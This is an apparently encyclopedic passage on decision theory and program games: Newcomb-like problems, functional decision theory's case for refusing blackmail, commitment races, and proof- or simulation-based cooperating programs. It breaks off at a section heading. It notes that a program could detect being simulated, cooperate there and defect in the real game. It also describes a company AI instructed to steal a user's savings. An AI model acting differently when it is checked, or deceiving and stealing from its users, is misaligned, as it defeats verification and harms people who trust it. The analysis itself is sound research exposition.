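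She also suggests that good ways of deliberating seem to conflict with good acts only if someone judges the deliberation as a whole and the act moment by moment. Judged as a whole, winning the million and drinking the toxin is better than doing neither, and the deliberation that leads to it is good too. Judged moment by moment, drinking looks bad by the afternoon, and so does continuing to deliberate in a way that leads to it. This is a good diagnosis of the dispute between Gauthier and his critics, but it doesn't settle which kind of judgment should guide the hitchhiker when the driver asks for the fare.

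### Causal, evidential and policy-based decision theories

Decision theorists ask the same question about agents whose choices others can predict. In causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that would cause the best results. In evidential decision theory, it picks the act that would be the best news, considering both what the act causes and what it indicates. The hitchhiker refuses to pay under both theories. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and since he already knows he was rescued, paying wouldn't give him any good news.

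The two theories lead to different choices if the hitchhiker has to decide before he knows whether he has been rescued. Suppose the driver has made up his mind with 99% accuracy, and the hitchhiker, blindfolded, must now choose whether his bank will pay the fare if he turns out to have been rescued. A causal decision theorist still refuses, because the driver's decision is fixed. An evidential decision theorist agrees to pay, because people who agree get $989,010 on average and people who refuse get $10,000.

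In policy-based theories, the agent pays even in the original case. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In this theory an agent chooses a complete policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each thing it might observe, and judges it by the beliefs it had before observing anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented functional decision theory in 2017. Here the agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks which output would have the best results everywhere that the procedure has an influence. This includes the driver's prediction, if he makes it by working out what the procedure would lead the hitchhiker to do. The argument for paying is then:

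1. The driver's prediction depends on what the hitchhiker's decision procedure would have him do in town.
2. If the procedure would have him pay, he gets $999,000, and if it would have him refuse, he gets nothing.
3. A rational agent acts on the policy with the best expected results, even after it has received the benefit.
4. So the hitchhiker should pay.

Supporters conclude that an agent of this kind needs no separate act of precommitment. This view goes further than Gauthier's, in which the hitchhiker has a reason to pay because he gave a sincere assurance. A policy-based agent would pay even if it had been unconscious in the desert and the driver had rescued it after predicting that it would pay.

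The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. If the driver is right with probability *p* about both kinds of hitchhiker, a policy of paying gives $999,000*p* on average, and a policy of refusing gives $1,000,000(1 − *p*). Paying is better if *p* is above about 50.03%. But the prediction must depend on what the agent would do. In one version of Kavka's story, a private investigator finds that past winners of the million drank the toxin less often than past losers. The scanner would then be detecting something other than a policy of drinking, and a policy-based agent would have no reason to drink. An agent also gains nothing from a good policy if others can't work out what it is, so these theories don't solve the problem of making an opaque AI system's commitments credible.

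### Objections to functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his criticisms in 2018. In one of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, he would probably never have been born. Following the theory, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position stays childless and happy. Schwarz uses such cases to dispute the claim that functional decision theorists do better. A defender can reply that if the father had reasoned like the childless man, the son would probably never have been born. Both comparisons are correct,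 but Schwarz's covers only people who already exist, while the defender's covers everyone who might have existed.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which keeping to a policy is fatal. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the person to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one. If she had predicted left, there would have been no bomb. She left a note explaining all this. A functional decision theorist still takes the left box and burns to death, because the policy of taking it is judged in advance, when it saves $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. By that standard, the policy is better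 unless dying is at least as bad as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

Defenders reply that MacAskill has picked the one unlucky case and ignored the others, in which people with this policy find no bomb and keep their $100. That is a good reason to want to have the policy before the predictor makes her prediction, but it is much less convincing to someone looking at the bomb, who is in the same position as Parfit's man with the coconut.

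MacAskill's principle is that someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. But the hitchhiker in town is also certain of the results, so by this principle he shouldn't pay the driver either. Someone who wants to pay the driver and avoid the bomb could use Gauthier's test. Paying leaves the hitchhiker better off than if he had never been disposed to pay, while burning to death is worse than having been disposed to spend $100 on the other box. But the predictor would foresee this reasoning, so anyone who follows it will almost always have to pay the $100.

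MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a predictor is modelling. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means in that country. A similar problem arises with a driver who rescues people with Scottish accents because Scots have usually paid. The driver may predict well without modelling anyone's reasoning, and a functional decision theorist with the right accent would then refuse to pay. If the driver's method gradually became more like a simulation, functional decision theory would at some point switch to recommending payment.

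One reply is to treat it as uncertain whether the driver is accurately modelling the hitchhiker's decision. Suppose the hitchhiker thinks there is a chance *m* that the driver is, and that otherwise the driver will rescue him anyway. A policy of paying is then better if *m* is above 0.1%, and the flip resembles the threshold in any other decision under risk. But this reply assumes that "modelling his decision" has a definite meaning, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged having no general account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output. The difficulty is smallest when the predictor can run the agent's own program.

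## Refusing blackmail: does a policy of never paying work?

A threat is pointless if the target has visibly bound itself to refuse before the threatener acts. Supporters of policy-based decision theories think a rational target can get the same protection without binding itself, just by being an agent that would refuse.

### The argument for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the case with a story called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

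A causal or evidential decision theorist who hears that the program is running will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. A functional decision theorist would refuse, so the blackmailer leaves her alone. Put generally, the argument is:

1. The threatener predicts how the target would respond to a threat.
2. The threatener makes a threat only if it expects to gain.
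3. Carrying out a threat costs the threatener something, so it gains only from targets that give in.
4. So it doesn't threaten a target that it expects to refuse.
5. It does threaten a target that it expects to give in, and that target pays.
6. So refusing is the better policy, and a rational target follows it even if a threat arrives.

The argument grew out of forum discussions about why a target that would have gained by swearing never to pay couldn't just act as if it had sworn. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an earlier version about an AI system that trades shares. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly demands $100 million from it to keep a computer virus inactive. If activated, the virus would cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each.

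Causal decision theorists can accept everything except the end of step 6. Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal decision theorists would even pay for a chance to commit to refusing. DiGiovanni (2023) concludes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that success against blackmailers is weak evidence for policy-based theories, because a causal decision theorist who sees blackmail coming can commit to refusing. The theories then differ only when the target did not foresee the threat or had no way to commit.

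### How many targets have to refuse

Suppose the threatener in the threat game has committed to doing the harm if a target refuses, and can't tell which targets will refuse. It gains 4 from each target that gives in and loses 1 on each that refuses. If a share *r* refuse, its average gain per target is 4(1 − *r*) − *r* = 4 − 5*r*. It still gains 1.5 on average if half the targets refuse, and it loses on average only if *r* is above 0.8.

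This threshold depends on how much the threatener loses by doing the harm. Alice, who demanded $1,000 from Bob and would lose $500 by pressing her button, needs more than a third of her targets to pay in order to profit. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail risks a thousand times what she could gain, so she should stop if even one target in a thousand refuses. If the harm costs the threatener almost nothing, nearly everyone has to refuse before threats become unprofitable.

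Below the threshold, refusing only hurts the refuser. If the threatener can't distinguish one refuser from 99 payers, its average gain falls only from 4 to 3.95. It therefore still threatens the refuser, who loses 6, while a payer loses 4.

This gives targets a collective action problem. Suppose there are ten of them, and the threatener must threaten all or none. If seven would refuse, the threatener still gains 5 by threatening. If nine would refuse, it would lose 5, so it threatens no one, including the one target that would have paid. All ten would be better off if all were known to refuse, but none wants to be among the first few to do so. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion in general as a public good, which everyone benefits from but each would rather leave to others. Policy-based agents can solve this problem if they all use the same decision procedure,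 since each can then treat its choice as settling what all of them do. Each would compare losing nothing by refusing with losing 4 by paying, and refuse. This solution fails if too many of the other targets use a different procedure.

### Threateners who predict badly

A threatener that can partly tell refusers from payers will spare some refusers only if it is accurate enough, and the accuracy required may be surprisingly high. Suppose it classifies 90% of targets of each kind correctly, and 10 targets in 100 are refusers. It then labels 18 targets as refusers, but 9 of them are payers. Because half of this group would pay, threatening them still earns 1.5 on average, so the threatener threatens everybody, including the refusers it identified correctly.

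If 50 of the 100 targets are refusers, the same threatener correctly labels 45 of them as refusers and mislabels 5 payers as refusers. Nine in ten of the targets it labels as refusers would refuse, so it doesn't threaten any of them. A refuser now has only a 10% chance of being threatened and loses 0.6 on average, while a payer loses 3.6. Refusers get this protection only if they make up more than about 31% of the population when the threatener is 90% accurate, or about 4% when it is 99% accurate.

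A target who refuses loses 6 whenever the threatener threatens her, and one who pays loses 4, so refusing is the better policy if refusers face threats less than two-thirds as often as payers do. In Soares and Fallenstein's story, the fraction is also two-thirds if the virus would cost the trading system exactly $150 million. In Mechanical Blackmail, it is one-thousandth. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so a functional decision theorist refuses. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she pays, which seems to be a slip.) Policy-based theories therefore don't always recommend refusing, and the case for refusing is weakest when the demand is small and the threatened harm is enormous.

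A target can reduce its expected loss from such mistakes by refusing only some of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail, if the target refuses with probability 0.2%, the blackmailer collects $998 and loses $2,000 on average, so the threat isn't worth making. If the blackmailer makes it anyway, the target loses about $3,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. The saving is much smaller in the threat game, because the target has to refuse more than 80% of the time to deter the threat. The policy also works only if the threatener knows the probability and believes that the target will stick to it. A threatener that only sees whether past targets paid might mistake a target that nearly always pays for one that always does.

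### Threateners who don't mind a refusal

A threatener may gain from carrying out a threat even if this target never pays. As in the chain-store game, doing the harm can build a reputation. The threatener loses 1 by doing the harm, but if this frightens one later target into giving in when it would otherwise have refused, the threatener gains 4, for a net gain of 3. A known refuser could even be an attractive victim, since making an example of someone requires a target who won't pay.

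Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a reputation for threats can benefit gangsters and school bullies, but usually does the threatener more harm than good because it makes others less willing to cooperate or trade.

Reputation also gives targets a reason to refuse. If giving in to one threat brings a second, and the target gives in again, it loses 8 in total. If it refuses the first threat and is then left alone, it loses only 6, so a causal decision theorist would refuse here too. Baumann gives the example of the United States' public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands. A government that expects many more kidnappings can justify such a policy without an unusual decision theory.

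Spite is harder to deal with. If a threatener enjoys the target's suffering enough to gain 1 from doing the harm instead of losing 1, it will go ahead whether or not it expects payment. By the counterfactual test this isn't blackmail, but the target may not be able to tell the difference, and an ordinary blackmailer benefits from seeming spiteful. Suppose ordinary blackmailers can identify refusers and leave them alone, while spiteful ones threaten everybody. A target that always pays loses 4 to either kind. A target that always refuses loses 6 to the spiteful kind and nothing to the ordinary kind, so refusing is better if fewer than two-thirds of the threateners it might meet are spiteful.

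### When the threat has already arrived

A blackmailer who perfectly predicts that a functional decision theorist will refuse to pay never sends her a letter. A blackmailer who predicts imperfectly sometimes sends one, and she then loses $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this loss and say that she refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, because agents who refuse do better on average.

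In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks instead that someone who already faces the threat should pay, though he grants that a person may be better off if others know he would refuse. The same disagreement arises over the bomb in the left-hand box. Real targets may find Schwarz's view more persuasive, since few can be confident that their blackmailer studied their decision procedure before making the threat.

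Even a policy-based agent has no reason to refuse a threatener who never considered what the target would do, unless paying would attract further demands. Someone who sends the same demand to every name on a list would have sent it to a refuser too. Since the target's policy doesn't affect whether it receives the threat, in the threat game it should pay and lose 4 rather than refuse and lose 6.

### XOR Blackmail

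The XOR Blackmail puzzle also involves a predictor, a letter and a demand for money, but it isn't about threats. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) In the version discussed in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this.

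| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| **She would refuse** | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose she gets the letter. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure she has them. An evidential decision theorist would rather learn she has no termites, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares add that knowing herself perfectly doesn't help, because she pays even if she already knows she will.

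But paying doesn't get rid of termites. As the table shows, a homeowner who would pay loses $1,000 more than one who would refuse if the house is clean, and the same amount if it has termites. Causal decision theorists refuse because paying can't affect the termites, and functional decision theorists refuse because their policy affects only the conditions under which the letter arrives.

Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version shows how expensive the mistake of paying can be. Their trading system believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and it receives a message from someone asking for $100 million. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. Even an evidential decision theorist would bind itself to refuse if it could do so before the message came.

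In XOR Blackmail, the sender neither causes the termites nor offers to remove them, so refusing to pay can't deter any harm. Causal decision theorists pay in Mechanical Blackmail but refuse in XOR Blackmail, which is good evidence that the two puzzles test different things. XOR Blackmail tests whether an agent should act on a correlation that its act doesn't help produce, and someone can answer that correctly without knowing how to deal with a real blackmailer.

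### Who adapts to whom

The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's story studies the target and then decides what to do. A threatener could instead commit, before learning anything about the target, to threatening everyone and harming anyone who refuses. This mirrors the target's policy of refusing no matter what the threatener does. The table shows the payoffs for each combination of policies, with the threatener's payoff first.

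| | Target gives in to threats | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener threatens only those who would give in** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Threatener threatens everyone** | 4, −4 | −1, −6 |

If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener does best to threaten only those who would give in, so the target receives no threat. If the threatener is certain to threaten everyone, the target does best to give in. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria. Each party would prefer that the other adapt, but both lose if neither does.

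Better prediction doesn't settle whether refusing to pay works. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly, and finds it equally plausible that the target verifies the threat and gives in, or that the threatener verifies the refusal and gives up. Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage, because the other party can make a commitment and rely on the predictor to notice it.

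The table does favour refusal in one way. Threatening everyone never earns the threatener more than threatening selectively, and it earns less against a refuser, so a threatener that couldn't influence the target's policy would have no reason to threaten everyone. But the purpose of threatening everyone is to influence that policy, just as the leader in the Stackelberg example committed to the worse of its two actions to change what the follower did.

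In his forum post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that agents who always respond to incentives are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. The argument for refusing assumes a threatener who always responds to incentives and a target who doesn't. It works very well in that case, but it doesn't explain why the roles shouldn't be reversed.

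People who expect capable agents to be free of blackmail argue that capable targets will see that giving in attracts threats. Capable threateners will expect such targets to refuse, and will see that threatening everyone would mostly leave them carrying out useless harms at a loss to themselves. Refusal is also easy to maintain once it is common, since refusers who never face a threat lose nothing, whereas a threatener that threatens everyone needs a steady supply of targets who pay. On this view, a threatener makes a mistake by committing to ignore the target's policy, and an agent clever enough to make that commitment credible would be clever enough to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly list as an advantage of functional decision theory that its followers give others no incentive to extort them.

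DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks this is overconfident. DiGiovanni writes mainly about bargaining, where a similar proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Such a policy prevents conflict if the other party chooses its best response to it. But the agent who adopts the policy deliberately avoids choosing a best response to the other party, for fear of exploitation, and the other party may reason the same way. It may make a demand that nothing can change because it expects many agents to give in to such a demand.

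The proposal would also work if nearly all capable agents arrived at the same policy, but DiGiovanni also doubts that they would. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. They may also face high-stakes conflicts long before they are as capable as the optimistic argument assumes. The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent agents would manage anyway, but its author soon added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw.

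DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and thinks extreme demands will be unusual because they are risky. The two sides disagree about how sure anyone can be of this. In the threat game, a threatener expects to gain from threatening everyone if it believes that more than one target in five will give in. An AI system with unusual values, or one that had met mostly timid agents, might well believe that. A target could correct the belief by proving that it would refuse, but only if the threatener looked at the proof before committing to its threat. A threatener that wants the target to adapt has a reason not to look.

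## Conditional commitment by readable programs

In a program game, each player submits a program without having seen the others, so nobody can gain an advantage by committing first. Each program then receives the other programs' source code as input and outputs an action, which lets each player's commitment depend on the others'. These actions determine the players' payoffs.

A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described programs of this kind in the 1980s. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also applies the theory to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. The theory assumes that each player runs the code it shows.

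### A program that cooperates with its own copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

1. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
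2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects.
3. Against a defector, the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating.
4. Both are less than 2, so neither player gains by switching.

A player gains nothing in this game by committing to an action, but a program is a response rule, and a player who changes it also changes what the other side does. This result doesn't depend on whether causal or policy-based decision theory is right, because the players choose their programs for the consequences, before either program runs.

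Comparing texts also avoids circularity. Suppose two people each promise to cooperate if the other does. They can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. The copy test gives a definite answer because it depends only on the other program's text, not on what that program will do.

This cooperative equilibrium is very brittle. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, although the comment doesn't change how either one works. The same happens if one player writes in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but only those they had thought of. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect.

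### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would look at what the other program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

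Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question got it wrong at first, himself included.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. Suppose there are two FairBots written by different people. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

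1. If *A* is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If *B* is provable, *A* is true for the same reason.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. The formal system can prove step 3 itself, because it follows from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

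The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence *S*: "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Suppose the system can prove that *P* is true if *P* is provable. If *S* is provable, the system can also prove that *S* is provable, since proofs can be checked mechanically. Together with *S*, this gives a proof of *P*, so by the assumption *P* is true. This argument shows that if *S* is provable, then *P* is true. That statement is *S* itself, so the argument proves *S*, and *P* follows.

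FairBots cooperate because they act on a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous. If their defection were provable, both would find the proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem their defection is provable.

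A real program can't search through proofs forever. Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches limited to proofs of at most *k* characters, and two FairBots with this limit still cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch and colleagues show that CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

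FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns its owner 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof requires slightly stronger axioms, because proving that another program's search will fail means assuming that the original axioms are consistent.

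### Results checked by machine

How DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other was an open problem until November 2026, when *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled it for a proof system that it specifies in full.

1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and the reverse.
2. In this proof system, the same exchange turns every proof into another valid proof of equal length, so a search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does.
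3. It follows that the two programs take opposite actions when they meet.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

With the payoffs above, DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets 0, whatever the limit on proof length. Both searches fail even though each program searches for a proof of a true statement.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a proof checker. They also corrected an example from Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues said it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but given a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. A proof that it defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. So if its defection is provable, it defects, and Löb's theorem then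 implies that it does defect.

Twelve programs can be paired in 78 ways, counting each program against itself, and Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 of these pairings. The other nine depend on an unsolved question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof will fail. Critch and colleagues had argued that it makes little sense to assume that designers are in equilibrium if they can't predict what their programs will do, and the correction to their own example supports this.

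### Cooperation by simulation

Finding proofs about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. A program could instead simulate the other program and copy what it does, but if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem by cooperating outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its action.

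Suppose *e* is 0.1 and both players submit this program. Each program in the chain of simulations has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating outright and ending the chain, so the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore get 2 with certainty.

A player who submits an unconditional defector instead gets 3 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2*e*. Cooperation is an equilibrium if this is no more than 2, so *e* can be at most 1/2. When *e* is 0.1, the defector averages 1.2. Defecting less often doesn't help, since a program that defects with probability *d* averages 2 − *d*(1 − 2*e*). The calculation assumes that a program can't detect when it is being simulated. A program that did so could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 3.

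The table shows what each program earns for its owner.

| | Own copy | Rewritten version of itself | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-only program** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − *e* |

Players can cooperate even if they choose different approaches. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that Oesterheld's program will copy whatever it does, so the argument from Löb's theorem works as before. Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with defectors, so PrudentBot needs a small change: it must require only a proof that the other program would probably defect against a defector. The program that cooperates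 only with copies of itself cooperates with none of these three.

Simulation is harder with three players because each program has to run two others, and if *e* is small, the simulations multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which running only one of the others isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it. Its payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also stops cooperating. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3.

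Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation a program runs, and the program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates. Every branch of the simulation then eventually ends, and the program can detect which program defected first.

### Fair splits and extortionate ones

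Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem" for program equilibria, named after a similar result about repeated games that circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. A set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

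Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem for two players in 2010, using abstract commitment devices in place of programs. Tennenholtz's programs can randomize while they run, whereas the devices in the 2010 model are deterministic. Players can choose among the devices at random, which also makes joint lotteries possible. They can also choose not to commit.

Readable programs can therefore make almost any agreement self-enforcing, including very unequal ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get the minimax payoff of 1 by defecting. Suppose the column player's program always cooperates with the row player's program, which cooperates 51% of the time in return. Each program defects if the other player submits any other program.

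- The row player gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49.
- The column player gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02.

Either player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so this is an equilibrium, as is mutual cooperation. The row player takes nearly all the gains, and the column player accepts because 1.02 is slightly more than 1.

The same is true of blackmail. In the threat game, programs can sustain surrender, which gives the threatener 4 and the target −4, or refusal with no threat made, which gives both 0. They can also sustain payoffs in between, such as 2 and −2, where the threatener takes its 4 points only half the time.

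Program games therefore fix the order of moves but don't determine who adapts to whom. Robust programs such as FairBot don't determine this either. They are designed to reach mutual cooperation, which is an obvious target in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but many games have no obvious target.

Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs with shared random numbers can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax. Without shared random numbers, these programs can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

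### Private information

These theorems assume that everyone knows the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended them to players who have private information. One of its examples is two countries on the verge of war over territory.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it expects 60 or 20 from fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, and makes one final offer. Offering 60 would avoid a war and leave country 1 with 40. If country 1 offers 20, it keeps 80 if country 2 is weak, but if country 2 is strong, they fight and country 1 expects 20. Offering 20 therefore gives country 1 an average of 68, which is more than 40, so it offers 20 and the countries fight one time in five.

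A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength, because a war destroys 20 points that the countries could have shared. But inspectors who assessed its army would also discover a weakness in its defences. If country 1 could then attack that weakness and make country 2 lose another 15 points, country 2 could expect at most 45 from proving its strength, an offer of 60 minus the 15 lost in the attack, so it would rather keep the inspectors out and fight.

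DiGiovanni and Clifton add programs that can make disclosure conditional. Country 2's program could admit the inspectors only if country 1's program will offer 70 to a strong opponent and leave the weak point alone. If country 2 is strong, it then gets 70 instead of 60, and country 1 gets 30 instead of 20.

Their theorem covers every feasible set of payoffs in which each player, given its private information, expects at least what it would get if the others punished it. These include all the efficient outcomes. In 2013 the economist Françoise Forges proved a version without disclosure, limited to agreements under which nobody gains by lying about their private information. Verified disclosure removes that limit because the programs respond to the facts themselves.

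To put this into practice, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted Oesterheld's program. The program sometimes cooperates outright, so a cheater can gain slightly, but by at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff if *e* is 1%. A more awkward problem is that a program's code may contain the secret it is supposed to protect. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed system, where the copies inspect each other and report only their decisions. The system would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They acknowledge that neither the institutions nor the AI systems of the time could do anything like this.

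### When only one side can read the other

In many situations only one player's program is open to inspection, and inspecting it isn't free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, the company takes all $150,000. Alice doesn't trust the company, so she keeps her money in the bank. The company then shares enough of the code that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do.

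One equilibrium is still for Alice to walk away. In the other, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the system blindly. Blind trust earns her 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average, the same as simulating. The company earns $25,000 by being honest and the same on average by cheating, since a cheating system gets to steal $150,000 one time in six. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would use it just as often, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time.

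Simulation helps both sides here because distrust is the only obstacle. In some other games, the simulating player would rather not be able to simulate. In this one, Row can simulate Column, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column plays L because L is better for Column whatever Row does. Row then does best by playing D, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row always simulates Column before choosing, being readable makes Column a Stackelberg leader, because Column can commit to R by submitting a program that plays it. Row sees this and plays U, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.

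Being able to simulate another player can create new threats in the same way. If a target can run a blackmailer's program and see that it would carry out the harm after a refusal, the target does better by giving in, and would have been better off unable to run the program. However, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always makes its best response to what it sees. Their model therefore leaves out targets that would refuse anyway, which are the targets policy-based decision theorists have in mind.

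A readable player can also exploit randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who learns the probabilities in the other player's strategy but can't predict the draw. In its trust game, if Alice trusts Bob, both gain 20 when he is honest, but she loses 100 and he gains 100 when he cheats. If Alice simulates Bob, she learns his chance of cheating and should trust him whenever it is below 1/6. Bob can therefore cheat almost one time in six and average about 33. Alice averages almost nothing, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation.

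### How much the programs need to see

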